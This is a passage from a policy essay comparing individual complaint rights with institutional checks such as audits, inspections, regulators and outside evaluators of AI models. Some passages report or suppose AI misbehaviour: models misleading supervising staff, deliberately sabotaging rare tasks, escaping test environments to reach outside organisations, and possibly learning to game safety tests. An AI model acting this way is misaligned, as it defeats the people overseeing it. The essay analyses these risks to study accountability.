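| The model misled the staff supervising it | Records of training and internal use | The developer |
| Managers cut safety tests short to meet a launch date | Internal messages and schedules | Staff |
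| The company broke its own safety policy | The policy and a full account of the tests | Staff and evaluators, and the public if the company publishes both |

A user can't settle the question about weapons by asking a chatbot. If it refuses, she learns only that the safeguards blocked her wording. If it answers, she probably can't tell whether the instructions would work, and trying them would be dangerous and illegal.

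Rare misbehaviour raises a statistical problem much like the one with the loans. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one task in a million. Someone who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1 percent chance of encountering sabotage that year, and might mistake it for an ordinary error. A developer whose customers run 10 million tasks a day would have about ten new cases in its records each day, though it would still have to recognise them. Testers would need to run about 3 million tasks without a single case to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. If the developer uses the model only internally, members of the public have no chance of seeing the problem.

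The AI Act gives the public little role in overseeing the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties, but complaints under Article 85 go to market surveillance authorities. Article 89 creates a separate right to complain about general-purpose models, but only for companies that build products on them. Anyone else can write to the Commission but has no clear right to an answer.

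California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Members of the public would rarely be the first to discover such deception.

Staff and outside evaluators are therefore the people best able to raise an alarm. An employee may know that a worrying result was left out of the published report, but she risks her job if she reveals it. Evaluators often depend on the developer for access and agree to keep some findings confidential. Laws that protect these people also create a right to complain, but they give it to those who have the evidence, who may not be the people most at risk.

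Outsiders can still compare what companies publish. If a company promises to run a particular test before every release but its report doesn't mention it, any reader can ask why. The contradiction in CK's credit assessment was useful for the same reason. But the company writes both the promise and the report, so it can avoid such contradictions by promising less.

Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that an organisation is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone who can penalise it for a poor justification. They think this role should not be left to isolated individuals, who have little information, few resources and little power, and should include a regulator with enough of all three. They were writing about systems that make decisions about people, but their argument applies even more strongly to frontier models, because someone worried that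 a model could help build a biological weapon has no decision about herself to ask about.

### Why keep individual rights?

One answer is that rights have purposes other than oversight. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) separates three concerns about algorithmic decisions: preventing errors and bias, making sure the reasons for a decision are legitimate, and respecting people's dignity. She thinks only individual rights can fully address the last two. A woman the bank turns down has good reason to want an answer even if the model is accurate and her question changes nothing for anyone else.

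This is a convincing reason to keep the rights, but it doesn't make them effective oversight, and Kaminski doesn't claim that it does. She proposes combining them with regulation of whole systems, in which public authorities and companies work together. Such regulation can fail if no outsider can hold those authorities and companies to account, so the rights and the regulation can support each other.

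Individual rights also help when a regulator does nothing. *The Case for Data Privacy Rights* (Kaminski, 2022) argues that relying only on central regulators creates predictable problems that individual rights can help solve. For example, regulators may lack staff or become too close to the companies they supervise. The US Federal Trade Commission averages only about ten privacy cases a year, according to *Privacy Qui Tam* (a qui tam lawsuit is one that a private citizen brings on the government's behalf). The people who complained about SCHUFA in Hesse got rulings only because they could go to court.

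Solove argues that using a privacy right often affects only the person who uses it, whereas a successful free speech case can strike down a law for everyone. That is fair for most access requests but less true of rights that people can enforce in court. OQ's case, for example, changed the rules for credit bureaus across the EU.

Criticism of individual rights can also make the GDPR look more individualistic than it is. Casey, Farhangi and Vogl argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (2019) that the debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation distracted people from its wider effects. The regulation gives authorities strong powers to investigate and penalise companies, which encourage companies to audit their own systems.

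Edwards and Veale list duties that apply even if nobody complains. Organisations must build data protection into their systems and assess high-risk uses of data in advance. If the assessment finds a high risk that they haven't reduced, they must consult the data protection authority. Many must also appoint a data protection officer.

An assessment could prompt the bank to compare its refusal rates for men and women, but the GDPR doesn't clearly require that comparison. An early draft specifically mentioned the risk of discrimination, but legislators moved this to the preamble. Regulators say in their guidance that assessments may still need to cover discrimination. Organisations don't have to publish their assessments. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2019) proposes using the assessment process to produce explanations at several levels, so that the explanation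 a person receives could draw on what the company knows about the whole system.

These duties show that the GDPR doesn't leave everything to individuals, despite the criticism that it does. They do less for someone harmed by a system that uses no personal data, because the GDPR doesn't cover such systems. Edwards and Veale give the example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while using only data about traffic and the road.

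### Can rights make things worse?

Waldman (2022) argues in *Privacy's Rights Trap* that individual rights make privacy each person's own responsibility, let technology companies decide what the law means in practice, and crowd out reforms that would limit what companies do. If he is right, adding more rights could leave people worse protected.

Solove points out that several American state privacy laws consist largely of individual rights and rules for handling them. When California's attorney general published examples from the first year of enforcement, most involved faulty privacy notices, missing opt-out links or unanswered requests. Solove thinks such violations attract regulators' attention partly because individuals can easily notice and report them. A company with a good request form but an unfair model might therefore escape attention.

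The claim about crowding out reform is harder to establish. The EU adopted extensive individual rights in the GDPR and still passed the AI Act, which relies mainly on duties for companies. Kaminski doubts that legislatures would pass privacy laws that lacked individual rights, or that such laws would work. It is hard to know whether American states would otherwise have passed stricter rules or no privacy law at all.

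The statistical argument is the strongest one for thinking that rights are insufficient. It holds even if every applicant is well informed and every company answers honestly, because an honest answer about one woman's loan doesn't include the refusal rates for men and women. The argument about frontier models is nearly as strong, since the public lacks the relevant evidence and might get it only after a disaster. Arguments about the time and effort it takes to use rights are weaker, because better forms, organisations and AI tools can reduce both.

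Individual rights can still help people correct a false debt or force a passive authority to defend its decision. They become harmful when a government offers them instead of rules for companies, or treats the absence of complaints as proof that a system is safe. Complaints can also take up staff time that an authority needs for inspections, as those about access requests do in Ireland.

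## Do institutional checks work better, and do they need complaints?

Institutional remedies are checks that don't require an affected person to act first. For example, a regulator with access to a bank's records could compare refusal rates for men and women, which no refused applicant can do.

The four tests change slightly when an institution does the checking. Someone still has to notice the fault and get evidence of it, but that person no longer has to be the one harmed, so the first two tests become much easier to pass. The third can be harder, because an auditor who finds that a model unfairly penalises people for moving house doesn't usually get them their loans. The fourth depends on whether anyone has to act on what the auditor found.

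### What inspectors and insiders can see

| Check | What it can reveal that a complainant can't see | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audit | Results for whole groups of applicants | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what data the company supplies |
| Impact assessment | Likely harms before anyone uses the system | An organisation's willingness to find fault with its own plans |
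| Inspection | Internal records and answers from staff | Legal powers, and inspectors who understand the system |
| Outside evaluation of a model | Dangerous abilities, and behaviour under test | Access from the developer |
| Incident report | Failures that the public never hears about | The company noticing them and admitting to them |
| Whistleblowing | Decisions that managers kept out of official documents | Staff who will risk their jobs |

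The best evidence that such checks work comes from outside AI. California's workplace safety regulator chooses some dangerous workplaces at random for inspection, without waiting for a complaint. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by about 9 percent more at the inspected workplaces.

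Audits depend more on their design. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more honestly and the factories cut their pollution.

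Insiders also find wrongdoing that auditors and regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the financial markets regulator 7 percent. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn about through their work.

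There is less evidence about impact assessments of AI. Article 27 of the AI Act will require banks to assess how a credit scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but this duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

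The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it gives them an above-median score, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

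The four-fifths rule also misses small gaps. The bank that refuses 10 percent of men and 12 percent of women approves 90 and 88 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. It could refuse up to 28 percent of women without breaking the rule. Outsiders could still see the gap if an audit published those rates.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

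The other 95 percent didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers an employer only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' role. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. European companies can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR in much the same way, by giving a human a large enough role in the decision.

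Employers may also publish only the audits that make them look good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. A company's lawyers might well advise against posting a poor result, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

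Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, partly because the city keeps no public register of them. By November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved.

They also found that many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and that this could hide a bad result. Suppose a tool advances 150 of the 300 men and 135 of the 300 women who stated their sex, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 400 applicants left the question blank, and 160 of them advanced. If 100 of those 160 came from a group of 200 men and the other 60 from a group of 200 women, the overall rates are 50 percent for men and 39 percent for women. The ratio is then 0.78, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which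 requires at least 0.8.

Some of these problems come from how little the law specifies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so the audits would have been of little use to Derek Mobley in his age claim against Workday.

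Even without enforcement, the law seems to have led some employers to stop using such tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether applicants to those employers now get fairer treatment, since human recruiters don't have to publish impact ratios.

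### An agency that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and it has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received very few complaints and had never looked into why.

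The department did once check some audits without waiting for a complaint, and found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own enforcement workbook. Researchers and campaigners had compiled the list of companies from published audits, so checking them could not have revealed an employer that ignored the law completely.

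The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. Either way, the department could read a public website without any special power. The law includes an institutional check but also relies on complaints from applicants, who mostly can't tell whether it covers the software that rejected them.

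### The AI Office's first inquiries

The European Commission has much stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models than any complainant has, and its AI Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is punishable in itself.

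In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

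By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether it can act, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment at all. If it doesn't, the regulator won't be able to act on behaviour that the public is least able to see.

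These inquiries didn't require a public complaint, but they depended on the companies looking for the incidents and admitting to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a company can miss one. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed those records in August only because they were gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

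Preparing for the evaluation had exposed the fourth incident, which the evaluator hadn't found. Inspections often expose problems this way, because people tidy their records before an inspector arrives.

AI systems come under a separate procedure from the models inside them. The AI omnibus put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI in the largest online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft rules for these cases, which the Commission published on 12 October. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them through outside advisers, to protect other firms' secrets.

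According to the Commission, the draft covers access to the file, procedural safeguards and time limits. These mainly concern the company under investigation, and none would entitle a complainant to a decision. A complaint about ChatGPT under Article 85 would presumably end up with the AI Office, which could use the information without telling the complainant how. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for better protection for outsiders who supply information. That would help employees more than ordinary users, because ordinary users have little to report and little to fear from OpenAI.

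### METR and Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer never intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

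The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No member of the public could have learned this from a complaint or an access request. But the reviewers worked only from the internal report and didn't test the models or examine the underlying records for this review. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

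Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

METR got more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the result was less open. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors, which is plausible because rivals would value a faster way to do AI research. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether it mattered.

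METR has questioned parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

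By the four tests, METR does well on noticing problems and fairly well on evidence. It can't make Anthropic fix anything.

### The case against relying on institutions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised METR or a similar group ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also has few staff, and it has the kind of ties to AI companies that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. By its own account, some of its staff have close social ties to people at those companies, and it shares a building with some of the companies' employees.

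Gyges is right about authority. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic don't change that, but they do suggest that METR's reviewers are more independent in practice than their social lives imply. Evaluators who depend on access still have a reason to soften their criticism, and it is hard to know how often they do.

A fully independent evaluator would still have trouble assessing AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" this risk is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly check. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. An official could therefore complete a checklist without learning much about the danger. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that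 other people can debate what it means.

Limited time and staff make these problems worse, as they do at data protection authorities. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

A new government can also stop an institution from working. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is the kind of discrimination that bias audits measure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, then decided to close pending complaints based only on such effects. Mobley's lawsuit continued because he didn't need the agency's support. This supports Kaminski's case for keeping individual rights alongside regulators.

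### Inspecting where the complaints are

Regulators can combine the two approaches by using complaints to choose what to inspect. Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 scoring systems, of which 100 are faulty, and can inspect 50 a year. If it chooses at random, it will find about five faulty ones. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 40 percent of faulty systems and 2 percent of sound ones draw a complaint with documents pointing to a specific error. The authority will then have such complaints about 40 faulty systems and 18 sound ones. If it inspects 50 of those 58, it will find about 34 faulty ones.

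But the other 60 faulty systems drew no such complaint, and an authority that only follows complaints will never inspect them. Some may have faults that no individual can see. If the authority reserves ten of its inspections for randomly chosen systems without such complaints, it will find about six fewer faults this year. But companies whose customers never complain will have some reason to be careful, and over several years the authority will learn how many faults it would miss by relying on complaints.

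The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used complaints in this way. It forwards complaints about lenders and credit bureaus to the companies, has published them in a database since 2012, and has used them to help choose which firms to examine. In 2022 it reported that the three largest credit bureaus had given relief in fewer than 2 percent of the complaints it studied from 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019, a drop no single complainant could have noticed. Publication can also put pressure on a bank without an inspection. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* that mortgage applications fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints after the database opened.

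In February 2025, however, the bureau's new leadership told its staff to stop examining companies. People could still file complaints, but those complaints could no longer lead to inspections.

Other complaint databases were never closely linked to enforcement. CBS News reported that New Yorkers reported more than 400,000 violations of the rules against unwanted sales calls in each of 2016 and 2017, but state officials referred two complaints from those years for enforcement. Vacancies and staff turnover had weakened the unit responsible.

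American car safety is a better model, because an investigation can lead to a recall that repairs every car with the fault. In October 2025 the regulator began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports that their driving software had broken traffic laws. But someone still has to spot the pattern in the reports. Drivers complained for years that their General Motors cars stalled, but the company didn't recall them until 2014. It later linked the cause, a faulty ignition switch, to 124 deaths.

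### Complaints about a whole market

In the UK, approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a whole market. The competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. The group doesn't need to identify a victim, and it can use research that few individuals could afford.

Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, complained in 2018 about companies charging loyal customers more than new ones. It estimated that this cost customers about £4 billion a year across five markets, including home insurance. Insurers had used customers' data to predict who would accept a higher price at renewal. Since January 2022, the financial regulator has banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones.

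This fixed a pricing practice for everyone, including people who had never compared their premium with a neighbour's. The regulator was already looking into insurance pricing, so it might have acted without the super-complaint. The deadline at least guaranteed an answer, and groups that complain under Article 85 of the AI Act have no such guarantee.

### Ombudsmen and expert alerts

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and can usually recommend changes but not order them. The Dutch and Australian ombudsmen both examined their countries' benefit scandals in 2017 but did not stop them. The New South Wales ombudsman did somewhat better with software that the state's revenue agency used to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. The agency issued 6,905 orders to take money this way in the 2011 financial year and more than 1.6 million in 2019.

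People complained that the orders had emptied their accounts, sometimes of welfare payments. After the Ombudsman raised these complaints, the agency started leaving a minimum sum in each account and later had staff authorise the orders. The Ombudsman still doubted that the process had been lawful and published legal advice on the question in 2021. An ombudsman can therefore turn a series of similar complaints into a change that applies to everyone, but only if the agency cooperates.

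For frontier models, the AI Act gives a similar role to experts. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office can then demand information or evaluate the model. The panel must give reasons for an alert but doesn't have to identify a victim, which suits dangers that no one could complain about until it was too late. The alerts have hardly any track record yet, and the companies hold most of the evidence the panel would need.

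### Applying one ruling to everyone

None of these designs directly prevents what happened under Robodebt, when officials lost hundreds of cases and went on making the same mistake. To prevent that, an organisation needs a duty to apply the result of a successful challenge to other people in the same position.

The US Social Security Administration has a limited duty of this kind. In the early 1980s it often obeyed a court ruling only for the person who had won. After years of criticism from judges and Congress, it adopted rules for applying a federal appeals court's decision to other claimants in the same region, even when it disagrees with the court. It publishes an "acquiescence ruling" to tell its staff what to change. But only an appeals court's decision triggers the duty. Australian officials never appealed their losses, so they could have avoided a similar rule.

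British financial rules use complaints to find wider problems. Banks had sold millions of people loan insurance that many didn't want or couldn't use, and Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about it in 2005. In 2010 the regulator told banks to look for the causes behind recurring complaints and to consider contacting customers who hadn't complained. The banks challenged this in court and lost in 2011. By the end of 2019 they and other firms had paid customers about £38 billion.

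Much of that money still went to people who made a claim, and the first of them had waited more than five years for the rules to take effect. But the duty didn't depend on a judge or on one persistent claimant. If it applied to the bank's scoring model, and the bank reversed one refusal because of the penalty for moving house, it would have to find out why it had made the mistake and consider writing to everyone else it had refused for the same reason.
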